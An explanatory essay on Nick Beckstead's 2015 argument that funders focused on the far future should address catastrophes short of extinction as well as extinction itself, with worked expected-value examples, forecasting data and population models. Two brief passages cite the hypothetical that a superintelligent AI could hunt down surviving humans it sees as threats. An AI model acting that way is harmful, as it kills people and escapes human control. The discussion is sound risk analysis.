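# Nick Beckstead on the long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks

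## The question Beckstead's post set out to answer

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (August 2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead considered whether a charitable funder concerned mainly with humanity's far future should work only on disasters that could cause human extinction or also on survivable ones. The funder has limited money and staff, and many more disasters could kill hundreds of millions of people while leaving most of humanity alive than could end the species. A common answer among people with this concern was to work on extinction alone, because the survivors of a lesser disaster would rebuild. Beckstead disagreed because he thought civilization might never fully recover from a large enough disaster, and that this possibility was serious enough for the funder to work on both kinds.

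Beckstead wrote the post for Open Philanthropy, a funder that began as GiveWell Labs, part of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and is now called Coefficient Giving. He came to the work from academic philosophy. Luke Muehlhauser (2013) recounts in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* that Beckstead had just finished a PhD at Rutgers University, spent a summer as a research analyst at GiveWell, and recently become a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University group that studied threats to humanity's long-term prospects. He was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time they give.

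### The dissertation behind the post

Much of the post's moral framework comes from Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The thesis argued that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is how our actions affect the course our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. Beckstead reasoned that humanity may survive that long, and that if so, the expected value of the future (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability) is astronomically large. He also argued that some things people can do now would improve that future, in expectation, by a fraction that isn't absurdly small, and he counted one part in a million as enough. A millionth of so large a value would still outweigh whatever good the same actions do in the near term. He called the supporting arguments "highly speculative"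 and said he wasn't very confident in the conclusion, but he thought it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

Philosophers who hold person-affecting views reject this way of adding things up. On the strict version, creating a person with a good life isn't good in itself, so the people who would never live if humanity died out don't count as a loss. Beckstead replied, in the interview with Muehlhauser, that extinction would then basically not matter except where it lowered the quality of life of people now alive, which he found very implausible. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, raises a different worry. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, it seems worse even than futures in which survival makes things much worse for many people, and Roberts finds that potentially very troubling. Beckstead leaves this dispute aside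 in the 2015 post because he wrote it for readers who already give the far future overwhelming weight.

The thesis also explains how disasters short of extinction could matter in the long term. Beckstead pictured humanity's trajectory as a set of graphs showing wealth, technology, happiness and so on over time. Some events only change how soon the world moves along these curves. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later. Other events change the curves themselves. His examples include the rise of Christianity and the framing of the US Constitution, which could easily have gone differently and which later generations found hard to undo. Extinction is the extreme case, but changes in values, social norms and political systems might also have very long-lasting effects, and Beckstead thought these smaller changes might deserve as much attention as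 existential risk. In the essay series *Better Futures*, William MacAskill (2025) has since developed a related idea, that a future in which humanity avoids catastrophe could still fall far short of what was possible.

### Two goals and two levels of catastrophe

Early in the post, Beckstead distinguishes two goals that a funder working on catastrophes could pursue. One is to minimize expected deaths. The other is to maximize long-term potential, which means helping humanity realize as much as it can of the value open to it. These goals can rank the same two projects differently. In an invented example, one project would certainly save a million people from an epidemic, and another would remove a 1-in-100,000 chance that all seven billion people alive will die. The extinction project saves 70,000 lives in expectation, so a funder minimizing deaths prefers the epidemic project. A funder maximizing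 long-term potential might also count future lives, as a rough proxy. If the future would hold a thousand times as many people as are alive today, the extinction project protects 70 million lives in expectation and ranks above the epidemic project.

Beckstead uses the long-term goal throughout. He had defended it himself, but his opponents also hold it, and it is the goal that makes disasters short of extinction look least important. A funder that counts only deaths would need little persuading that a pandemic that kills 300 million people is worth preventing.

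He then sorts catastrophes by their direct effects. A level 1 event is a continuous chain of events that kills hundreds of millions of people, as an extreme pandemic might. A level 2 event is a continuous chain of events that ends in human extinction, such as a pandemic engineered to kill everyone. Read literally, the first definition also covers extinction, but the comparison only makes sense if level 1 excludes it, as it does from here on. Because the chain must be continuous, a war that kills a billion people is a level 1 event even if it weakens the societies that follow and so contributes to their extinction in a separate plague two centuries later. Beckstead concedes that some events will be hard to classify.

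Beckstead distinguishes two positions. Level 2 focus is the view that a funder concerned with humanity's long-term potential should work almost exclusively on level 2 events. Dual focus is the view that such a funder should work on both level 1 and level 2 events, because the threat to that potential from level 1 events is not small in comparison.

Beckstead's post introduced new labels because people were using "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" differently. Open Philanthropy used "global catastrophic risk" for anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to extinction. Some other specialists reserved that term for events that kill a substantial share of the world's population without ending the species, and reserved "existential risk" mostly for events that would directly end it. The philosopher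 Nick Bostrom's formal definition of existential risk is wider, covering both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development.

Under the formal definition, a war that killed a tenth of humanity would be an existential catastrophe if it permanently wrecked civilization's prospects, but not if civilization got back on course. Nobody could tell from the death toll which would happen. Calling the war "existential" or "merely catastrophic" at the outset therefore assumes an answer to the question Beckstead wanted to explore, whether level 1 events are existential risks. His own labels depend only on how many people die and whether anyone survives.

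### The case for working only on extinction

Beckstead thinks level 2 focus rests on the moral claim that the value of the very long-term future overwhelms all other considerations, and the factual claim that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, with its long-term prospects relatively unchanged. Anyone who accepts both claims should put nearly all their effort into preventing extinction. Beckstead associated the view with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI), and many effective altruists who focused on the very long term.

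Beckstead illustrates this view by quoting Muehlhauser, who had been MIRI's executive director and by 2015 was an analyst at GiveWell. In explaining why AI might be the most urgent existential risk, Muehlhauser contrasted a full existential catastrophe with "a merely billions dead catastrophe". He argued that humans are smart and adaptable, so enough of them to preserve the species would survive a nuclear war, a supervirus, a supervolcano or many kinds of asteroid impact, for example in underground bunkers stocked with food, water and medicine. But a superintelligent machine could seek out any survivors it recognised as a threat to its goals. This is a good argument that few disasters would kill everyone, but the case for level 2 focus also depends on what survivors and their descendants would go on to build, which the argument doesn't address.

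Muehlhauser had stated the practical consequence more bluntly a year and a half earlier, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014). Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, pointed out that half of its preliminary investigations into possible causes concerned global catastrophic risks. Muehlhauser answered that they covered the risks "that knowably don't matter", given where he thought most of the value was. Karnofsky did not think it was important to distinguish very sharply between global catastrophic and existential risks.

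The intuition behind Muehlhauser's answer goes back at least to Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, but he believed the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If civilization's whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. Killing the last one per cent may prevent all the rest. Parfit thought that even non-utilitarians who put little value on the mere sum of happiness, and care instead about science, art and progress toward a just world, should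 agree, since the highest achievements of these kinds would come in future centuries.

Parfit's comparison supports a level 2 focus only if the surviving one per cent go on to have the long future that extinction would prevent. He wrote that the difference "may" be that large, and he gave no argument about recovery. He also compared only how bad the outcomes would be, not how likely they are, and a funder has to consider both.

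In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. Even if all of them were biological humans, about ten billion to a star, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom argued that the chance of settling it at all still matters far more than how soon technology makes that possible, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect is a matter of years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, which is consistent with one per cent of a billion years being ten million. He concluded that for standard utilitarians the whole imperative comes down to "Minimize existential risk!" *The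 Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which defends giving priority to the far future, cites Bostrom's paper and Beckstead's dissertation as precedents.

Bostrom meant existential risk in the wide sense, though, which includes permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. He was contrasting safety with speed, not extinction with lesser disasters. His arithmetic still helps to explain why recovery matters so much. Suppose a level 1 event set civilization back by a thousand years and history then continued as before. At Bostrom's rate of exchange, that delay is about as bad as a one-in-a-million increase in existential risk. If the event instead brought a one per cent chance of permanently and drastically curtailing what civilization could become, it would be ten thousand times worse. In the terms of Beckstead's dissertation, the question is whether a level 1 event only shifts the curves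 in time or changes their shape.

### Karnofsky's doubts and Beckstead's different route

One way to resist level 2 focus is to doubt that the far future should count for so much. Karnofsky expressed this doubt in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014). He accepted that most of a funder's impact may come through effects on future generations, and said this made him more interested in scientific research and catastrophic risks. But he placed "only limited weight" on Bostrom's argument. Although he saw no obvious analytical flaw in it, it relied on specific predictions about a distant future, and he could find little support for them except speculation. He did not think it rational to let such an argument dominate his beliefs and actions.

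Karnofsky also argued that a funder could accept all of Bostrom's conclusions, including that the far future matters enormously, and still not know what to pay for. When the options are very uncertain, he argued, it can be rational to do a smaller good that one is confident about, such as giving to the charities GiveWell recommends. He thought people who took clear opportunities to do good had a far better record, even judged by long-run effects, than people who acted on uncertain theories about where the most value lay. The steam engine was one of his examples. And since Bostrom's definition of existential risk seemed to include permanent stagnation, "minimizing" it might include any contribution to general human empowerment. In an email exchange with Beckstead, later published as *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead*, he made the similar point that placing great value on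 a one per cent improvement in the far future seemed to him to favour broad improvement over work on existential risk. Brian Tomasik went further on one point in a comment under the GiveWell post, where he said he thought there was much more scope for changing how the future goes if humanity survives than for changing whether it survives.

Beckstead grants the people he is addressing their moral claim in full and disputes the factual one. If he had built his case on doubts like Karnofsky's, they could easily have replied that they gave the far future more weight than Karnofsky did. Beckstead thought recovery from a level 1 event was significantly more likely than not, but not certain, and that level 1 events were much more likely than level 2 events, with AI as a possible exception. On those assumptions, someone who cares only about long-term potential still has reason to work on both. Bostrom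 and Muehlhauser were among those who commented on a draft, though Beckstead notes that this doesn't mean they agreed with it.

Beckstead mentions but sets aside three easier arguments for dual focus: work on level 1 events may win broader support because people generally think them more likely, such events may be easier to think about and prepare for, and a funder might doubt that long-term potential is the right goal. He also doesn't claim that level 1 and level 2 events are the only things that matter for humanity's potential. The ordinary good that people do may also have long-run effects, and his argument for dual focus doesn't depend on how large those effects are.

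## Comparing the two kinds of risk, with a worked example

The case for dual focus depends on a calculation that Beckstead describes but doesn't carry out. It multiplies the probability of a level 1 event by the chance that civilization never fully recovers, then compares the result with the probability of extinction. A formula makes it easier to see which estimates the conclusion depends on.

Let p₁ be the probability of a level 1 event over some period, such as this century. Let q be the chance that civilization would not fully recover from it, and f the share of its long-term potential that humanity would lose in that case. The expected loss from level 1 events is p₁ × q × f. Extinction loses all of that potential, so the expected loss from level 2 events is their probability, p₂. The two losses are equal when q × f equals the break-even value, p₂ / p₁.

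The post doesn't give the formula or any figures for it. Beckstead says only that p₁ is much greater than p₂ for most risks, that full recovery is "significantly more likely than not", and that he guesses the two totals are "in the same rough ballpark". He adds that he and his colleagues might substantially change their approach to catastrophic risks if they changed their view on this.

Beckstead's phrase "significantly more likely than not" is consistent with a q of 30 per cent or of 1 per cent. If failure to recover means losing everything, level 1 events would need to be a little over three times as likely as extinction to carry the same expected loss when q is 30 per cent, and a hundred times as likely when q is 1 per cent.

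### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p₁ is 10 per cent, p₂ is 0.5 per cent, q is 5 per cent and f is 1. The expected loss from level 1 events is 10% × 5% × 1 = 0.5%, the same as the expected loss from extinction. So a funder could be 95 per cent confident of full recovery after a level 1 event and still have to give the two kinds of event equal weight. If q falls to 1 per cent, level 1 events count one fifth as much as extinction, which is arguably still roughly comparable.

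Now suppose that p₁ and p₂ are both 5 per cent, with q back at 5 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.25 per cent from Level 1 events and 5 per cent from extinction, which is twenty times as much. The argument therefore weakens for any risk where extinction is about as likely as a lesser disaster, as Beckstead thought might be true of AI.

A 20 per cent chance of a future that is a quarter less valuable is as bad, in expectation, as a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. So someone who thinks permanent ruin is very unlikely could still estimate a substantial q × f because they worry about moderately worse values or institutions.

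### How much likelier are the lesser disasters?

Beckstead thinks a pandemic, natural or engineered, is much more likely to be a level 1 event than to kill everyone. He also thinks a nuclear conflict is much more likely to cause extreme disruption than to cause extinction through a nuclear winter after an all-out exchange between the United States and Russia. Climate change might conceivably cause extinction in some unknown way, but he thinks it is much more likely to cause extreme disruption short of that. He says the same of geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. He says these judgments are consistent with Open Philanthropy's summary of its risk investigations, published that March.

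*How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015), an earlier paper on disaster shelters, gives some of the reasons for thinking p₂ is small. It cites a 1979 US government estimate that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of Russians in the first 30 days. Famine could kill many more, but there would still be grain stockpiles, livestock and fish. To kill everyone, a pandemic would have to reach more than a hundred "largely uncontacted" peoples, which Beckstead thought would take a special effort.

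A forecasting tournament later produced estimates for several of these comparisons. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and asked them about risks up to 2100. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median answers. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The catastrophe figures include extinction, so the table shows catastrophe minus extinction, which is closer to p₁. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' figures as 20 per cent for catastrophe and 6 per cent for extinction.

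| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe short of extinction | Extinction | Break-even q × f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (superforecasters) | 3.9% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens (superforecasters) | 0.79% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens (superforecasters) | 1.0% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| All risks, including AI (superforecasters) | 8.05% | 1% | 12% |
| All risks, including AI (experts) | 14% | 6% | 43% |

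For nuclear war and pandemics, these forecasts support Beckstead. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe short of extinction was about fifty times as likely as nuclear extinction, so a funder who puts q × f at 2 per cent should give the two risks about equal weight. The case is harder to make across all risks, because on the experts' figures a level 1 event would have to destroy, in expectation, over two fifths of humanity's potential for the two risks to matter equally.

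The calculation is rough, because subtracting one group median from another doesn't give any one person's view. It's also unclear which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, but accuracy over three years may not carry over to forecasts for 2100.

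### Where the comparison can go wrong

It is easy to count extinction twice. Without the subtraction, the experts' break-even value would be 30 per cent instead of 43. The double counting is harder to spot when extinction is delayed. If a level 1 event contributes to extinction only generations later, that loss belongs in q, and including it in p₂ as well would count it twice.

The estimates of p₁ and q also have to cover the same disasters. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold leaves out a pandemic that kills 300 million, which Beckstead would count as a level 1 event. Including such pandemics raises p₁ but presumably lowers the average q, since civilization should recover more easily from smaller disasters. Combining a p₁ that includes these smaller disasters with a q estimated for the death of half of humanity would exaggerate the risk.

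People also sometimes confuse survival with recovery. Beckstead's shelter paper suggests that isolated peoples who live without modern technology might be among the most likely to survive a catastrophe, but might be less likely than others to rebuild an advanced civilization. And a society could rebuild its industry and still end up with worse values or institutions than before. So q has to include every way the survivors could fail to recover fully, and it could be large even if they were almost certain not to die out.

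Finally, an extra dollar may do more good against one risk than the other even when their totals are equal. In the first worked example, suppose one grant would cut the probability of a level 1 event by a hundredth, from 10 to 9.9 per cent, while another of the same size would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, from 0.5 to 0.45 per cent. The second grant would prevent ten times as much expected loss. This could easily happen if hardly anyone was working on extinction and the best opportunities were still open.

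### Shulman's objection and the case of disaster shelters

In a comment under the post, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had reviewed a draft, agreed that the expected long-run harm from lesser catastrophes is often similar in size to the harm from extinction-level versions of the same event. But he thought that most institutions give extinction no extra priority for its long-run effects, and that there is often barely any scientific literature on it. His examples were nuclear winter and the most extreme climate scenarios. So there might be neglected opportunities to reduce specifically the extinction-level part of a risk.

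Beckstead replied that the post was about importance, not neglect, and that people who favoured extinction work had mostly argued from importance too. He also thought level 1 events were about as neglected as level 2 events. All aspects of the risks from atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) and geoengineering received very little attention, and he knew of no discussion of how geoengineering might cause extinction. Nobody discussed extinction from natural pandemics or geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that can damage power grids), but extinction was exceedingly unlikely from pandemics and essentially impossible from storms. There was little discussion of nuclear winter, but governments and philanthropists still gave substantial attention to reducing the risk of war between the United States and Russia, which would be the main way to prevent the worst version.

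The reply is more convincing for some risks than for others. Beckstead concedes that much less work is done on engineered pandemics than on natural ones, and that engineered pandemics account for more of the extinction risk, which is roughly the pattern Shulman described. But he answers that engineered pandemics that fall short of extinction are still much more likely than those that cause it, and are also neglected. That gives a funder a reason to work on engineered pandemics in general, but it doesn't settle which projects to choose. Detecting outbreaks early might help against both the extinction-level pandemics and the lesser ones, while protecting a small group from a pathogen designed to kill everyone would help mainly against extinction.

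Beckstead thought Shulman's point came closest to being true for disaster shelters, which are meant to help humanity recover from catastrophes that would otherwise cause extinction. But he had already studied shelters, with funding from GiveWell, and concluded that building more would probably add little. A shelter only helps if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilization recover when the people outside could not do so alone. Hostile AI would probably find the occupants, while many other disasters would leave plenty of survivors elsewhere.

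In the shelter paper, Beckstead found only two proposed disasters in which a shelter's occupants might plausibly be the sole survivors of a period of intense destruction. One was a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and the other was a cobalt bomb, a hypothetical nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. He doubted that either would leave only the occupants alive. According to the public record, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, and its radioactive material probably wouldn't spread evenly enough to kill everyone. Other people already had some of the protection a shelter would offer, including the crews of nuclear submarines, who can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Switzerland had bunkers for its whole population, stocked with four and a half months of food.

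He was more hopeful about shelters in a famine or a social collapse. Their supplies would be a tiny fraction of what remained in the world, but a secret, isolated group might keep enough food for itself when sharing would leave everyone starving. A shelter could also bring together food, tools and people with the right skills while other survivors were scattered. Even so, he guessed that ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security work, or testing ways to expand food production quickly after a disaster, would do more. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* is more favourable, finding that refuges "show much promise" despite difficulties such as producing food and removing waste heat underground.

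Shulman agreed with Beckstead that the neglect of long-run effects was only one of several factors to multiply together, and that shelters, which that factor favoured, were already well funded for other reasons. Neither estimated how much a given grant would reduce either kind of risk.

### What population models add

Alexandrie and Eden (2023) give an economic model of this extra dollar in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a working paper that became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They imagine policymakers who care only about people now alive and divide a fixed budget among many risks. These policymakers move money to wherever it saves the most lives, until the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives in expectation. A small funder who also cares about future people should then look for the risk where saving a present life preserves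 the most future lives.

Let C(m) be the probability of an event after policymakers spend m on preventing it. Let U be the fraction of the present population that would survive the event, and W the fraction of all present and future lives that would remain. Policymakers allocate their budget best when C′(m) × (U − 1) is the same for every risk. The funder's gain per dollar, C′(m) × (W − 1), is then proportional to (1 − W) / (1 − U). Alexandrie and Eden call this the long-term value ratio. It is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost.

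Extinction eliminates 100 per cent of people now alive and 100 per cent of all lives, including future ones, so the ratio of the second percentage to the first is 1. A disaster that kills 10 per cent of people now alive and eliminates 2 per cent of all lives has a ratio of 0.2, so preventing extinction is five times as cost-effective. But if the population stays 10 per cent lower forever, the ratio is 1. Preventing extinction therefore has special priority only if the population at least partly recovers after lesser disasters.

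This ratio can also be written in Beckstead's terms if the number of lives stands in for long-term potential. For a level 1 event, the ratio is q × f divided by the share of people killed. In the first worked example q × f was 5 per cent, so for a disaster that kills 10 per cent of people the ratio is 0.5. An extra dollar would do twice as much good preventing extinction as preventing the disaster, even though the two total risks are equal. This illustrates Shulman's objection that policymakers who ignore the long run spend too little on preventing extinction.

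Whether population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden compare three models:

- If social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves the population half as large as it would otherwise have been, indefinitely. The ratio is 1.
- In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit population, survivors have more land and income each. They have more children until numbers return to the old limit, so the ratio is below 1.
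- In the Barro-Becker model, which economists commonly use to study modern fertility, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but higher wages also make time spent raising them more costly. With standard parameter values, population partly recovers from losses below about 13 per cent, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio peaks for disasters that kill roughly 35 per cent.

They caution that the third result shows only that ratios above 1 may be possible. Another result doesn't depend on those parameter values. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories and other capital, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, so parents have no economic reason to change how many children they have, and the population stays at half its former size. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie adds that this holds in all three models only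 if natural resources shrink in the same proportion. If the farmland survived the war, a Malthusian population would grow back.

The main difficulty is that these models have to stay true for so long. Alexandrie and Eden illustrate their argument with a programme that costs about $45,000 per life saved. It provides malaria nets and gives the recipients enough capital to keep capital per person constant. Using an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, they calculate that $100 spent this way would add some 275 billion future lives, over a thousand times that paper's estimate for biosecurity. They don't want readers to take the figure literally, because it depends on one theory of family size holding indefinitely, and technology may change how people reproduce. They also grant that resource limits might return if families who want more children become more common,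 or if AI drives very rapid growth.

The assumptions about policymakers are also questionable. Governments may not spend efficiently even by their own standards. There may also be no separate budgets for mild and extinction-level pandemics, since the same spending on disease surveillance can reduce the risk of both. The model also tracks only population size, which leaves out most of what worried Beckstead. A population could return to its old size under a worse political system, which wouldn't be a full recovery in his sense.

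### More than one collapse

The simple formula leaves out the possibility that a civilization that recovers might collapse again. Some effective altruists have since built models in which civilization can collapse and rebuild many times before it either goes extinct or reaches a secure state, for example by settling other star systems. These models compare the chance of ever reaching a secure state with and without a given disaster.

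This simplified version again uses invented numbers. Suppose civilization today has a 50 per cent chance of reaching security, a 25 per cent chance of extinction and a 25 per cent chance of collapse. Suppose also that survivors always rebuild, but that each rebuilt civilization has a 45 per cent chance of security, a 30 per cent chance of extinction and a 25 per cent chance of another collapse. These odds are slightly worse because earlier civilizations used up the easiest fuels and ores. A rebuilt civilization's chance of eventually reaching security is 0.45 / (1 − 0.25), or 60 per cent. Today's overall chance, including recovery after a collapse, is 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 65 per cent.

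A collapse now would therefore lower the chance of a good future from 65 to 60 per cent, a loss of about 8 per cent of humanity's prospects, even though rebuilding was certain. That is more than the 5 per cent needed to match extinction in the first worked example. Extinction is also a smaller loss here than it would be if a good future were certain, because humanity had only a 65 per cent chance of one. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations like these often ignore this background risk and so overstate the value of preventing extinction.

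The extra loss in the example comes entirely from the worse odds after each collapse. If rebuilding were certain and every rebuilt civilization had the same odds as today's, the only loss from a collapse would be time, however often it happened. If survivors became more careful with dangerous technology, their odds might even improve.

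## Judging whether civilization would recover

The comparison between level 1 events and extinction depends heavily on q, the chance that civilization would never fully recover. Beckstead had no way to measure q. His general argument is that we know too little to be confident of recovery, because progress over the last few centuries has no parallel in history, scholars disagree about what caused it, and nothing as severe as a level 1 event has happened since it began.

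Beckstead's idea of progress includes higher incomes and better technology, as well as the spread of democracy and tolerance, the abolition of slavery, the civil rights movement, women's equality, and the lowest rates of violence per person in human history.

Most of the research Beckstead found on the Industrial Revolution was about why it began in Europe and not in Asia. He wanted to know why it happened at all, so he asked several historians and economists. David Christian, a historian who works on very long timescales, thought some form of industrialization was essentially inevitable once a species could pass large amounts of knowledge between people and across generations. Christian said that Afro-Eurasia, the Americas, Australasia and the Pacific developed along similar paths at different speeds, despite having little contact with each other. He cautioned that historians are often suspicious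 of claims that anything was inevitable.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr disagreed. He thought the Industrial Revolution needed an unusual scientific culture that valued experiment, questioned authority, looked for laws behind natural events and tried to turn discoveries into useful technology. He thought that if Britain hadn't industrialized, somewhere else in Europe would have, but that without Europe, other countries would never have developed computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Joel Mokyr* (2026), Mokyr describes how progress stopped in China, a sophisticated society with high literacy. Almost none of the Chinese innovations that the historian Joseph Needham catalogued date from after 1400, and the Chinese lost the ability to make the elaborate clocks they had built in the eleventh century.

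Historical evidence can't settle the disagreement. Luisa Rodriguez, who later studied how humanity might recover from a collapse, notes that farming began separately in several places, so it would probably begin again. Industrialization happened only once, but that is weak evidence that it was a fluke, because by the eighteenth century ideas and goods travelled so widely that a second, independent industrial revolution had little chance to occur.

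Survivors would also know that engines, vaccines and electricity were possible, and they would have books and wreckage to study. This would help them more with rebuilding machines than with recreating Mokyr's scientific culture. Even for machines and materials, an example isn't always enough. In Wiblin and Harris's podcast interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), Rodriguez points out that Roman concrete stood in plain view for centuries before anyone made modern concrete, around 1800.

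Beckstead compares our position to that of someone who is looking after a sapling but has little experience with them and doesn't understand how they grow. If they cut off 40 per cent of its branches, or left it without water for 20 per cent longer than ever before, they couldn't be confident that it would still become a great redwood, even if they knew it would survive the shock. This is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't settle how much doubt we should have. An inexperienced gardener also wouldn't know that many saplings recover from heavy pruning.

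### How a disaster could do lasting damage

Beckstead also describes specific ways a level 1 event could cause permanent harm, some of which begin with damage to science. He suggests that scientific progress may need enough researchers with tacit knowledge (know-how that people learn by working with experts and can't easily get from books), students able to absorb it, inventors who can turn discoveries into technology, and institutions that support them all. Fairly few places are strong in innovative science. A disaster that hit those places hardest could stall progress for decades or slow it to its pre-industrial pace.

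A long stall would give other things time to go wrong. Another disaster might kill everyone. Natural disasters on that scale are rare, but human-made ones may not be, because people can keep using and spreading weapons even when they can no longer invent anything new. Civilization might also burn nearly all its fossil fuels before finding replacements, or let climate change build up for hundreds of years without the technology to deal with it, which would make it much harder to industrialize again. Scientific culture might also never return, leaving humanity without technologies such as those needed to settle space. Rodriguez is less worried about fuel because she thinks charcoal, hydropower, wind and sunlight could supply much of the energy a new industrial society would need, though she expects scarcer resources to slow recovery.

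The other mechanisms involve social progress. Beckstead worries that a culture opposed to openness, tolerance and equality could come to dominate the world and stay dominant, even if civilization went on to settle the stars. An authoritarian state might gain the kind of influence the United States has today. The long decline in wars between states might reverse while weapons kept improving. Less wise people in a more violent world might also make irreversible mistakes with new technologies such as advanced AI, genetic enhancement and geoengineering.

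These mechanisms can also combine. Suppose a pandemic kills 800 million people, many of them in the large, well-connected cities that have the leading universities and laboratories. Experienced scientists die before they have trained successors, and research stalls for decades, but people still know how to make the weapons they had before. The democracies that suffered most lose influence to an authoritarian state that suffered less. That state and its rivals start secret biological weapons programmes like the Soviet Union's, which employed tens of thousands of researchers during the Cold War. Eventually there is a war in which one of these weapons kills everyone, or the dominant state avoids war and uses advanced technology to make its rule permanent.

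Any of these steps might not happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a long stall has a 30 per cent chance of happening, a stall has a 20 per cent chance of leading to authoritarian dominance, and that dominance has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction or an equally bad permanent regime. The whole sequence would then have a probability of 0.6 per cent. If level 1 events were twenty times as likely as extinction, the expected loss from this sequence would be 12 per cent of the expected loss from extinction. A handful of similar sequences could make the two risks comparable. But detailed stories like this tend to seem more likely than they are, and nobody has good data for any of the steps.

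### What past disasters can tell us

Beckstead gives these estimates for some of the worst disasters in history:

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1350 | 75–200 million | 17–45% |
| 1918 flu pandemic | 50–100 million | 3–5% |
| First World War | 15–65 million | 1–4% |
| Second World War | 40–85 million | 2–4% |

Beckstead thinks these events mostly didn't threaten civilization's progress, although the Second World War could have ended in a way that did. The three modern disasters killed at most about 5 per cent of humanity, so they are a poor guide to a disaster that kills a third. The Black Death was that large, but it happened before rapid progress began.

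Jim Terry, a reader of the post, objected to the claim that there is "essentially no precedent" for level 1 events. On some estimates, the Black Death killed enough people to count. Terry argued that if the threshold is 5 per cent of the world's population, the Mongol conquests also count, since they killed perhaps 20 to 25 per cent, as do the Plague of Justinian and China's Wars of the Three Kingdoms, which each killed perhaps 10 to 25 per cent. He also thought the suggestion that past disasters had done little lasting damage was speculative, since nobody knows how history would have gone without them. The Mongols destroyed the House of Wisdom, a centre of learning in Baghdad, and Terry thought their conquests might explain why the Muslim world lost its lead over most of Europe. The fall of the Western Roman Empire may have set back technology and society without an especially high death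 toll.

If Terry is right, Beckstead overstated how unprecedented level 1 events are, but he had more reason to fear them than he realized. China may be another example. Rodriguez cites the historian Eric Jones, who thinks China was beginning to industrialize under the Northern Song dynasty, when it had blast furnaces, movable type and water-powered textile machinery. That growth stalled in the thirteenth century as the Mongols conquered the Song. But all these disasters spared large parts of the world, where people kept inventing things that later spread. A modern disaster could hit every major centre of science at once.

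Colin Rust, commenting under the post, drew a more hopeful lesson from the Black Death. Historians usually say it helped the survivors, especially in Western Europe. Labour became scarce, so wages rose, peasants could move more freely, and serfdom largely disappeared. Beckstead replied that the plague still doesn't show that modern progress would survive a similar shock, because there was no rapid progress at the time for it to interrupt. This is a fair reply, but it also weakens Terry's examples, because if the modern world is too different for the Black Death to be reassuring, we can't learn much about it from the Mongol conquests either.

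The benefits of the plague are disputed. Rodriguez cites the economic historian Gregory Clark, who found that the gains disappeared within a century. The plague also left fields, tools and buildings intact, while a nuclear war would not.

Rust's other example, the First World War, was less reassuring. It was too small to be a level 1 event, but it killed many scientists, including the physicist Henry Moseley, and arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 flu and the Second World War. Disasters may cluster, making a second one more likely while the world is still recovering from the first.

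### Whether a disaster could help

Beckstead considers three ways in which a level 1 event might improve humanity's prospects. It might serve as a warning and lead people to prepare for worse disasters. It might interrupt a form of progress that is harmful because of its effects on the environment, animals, equality or traditional cultures. Or it might set back industry more than science and society, so that humanity would be more mature by the time it developed dangerous technologies.

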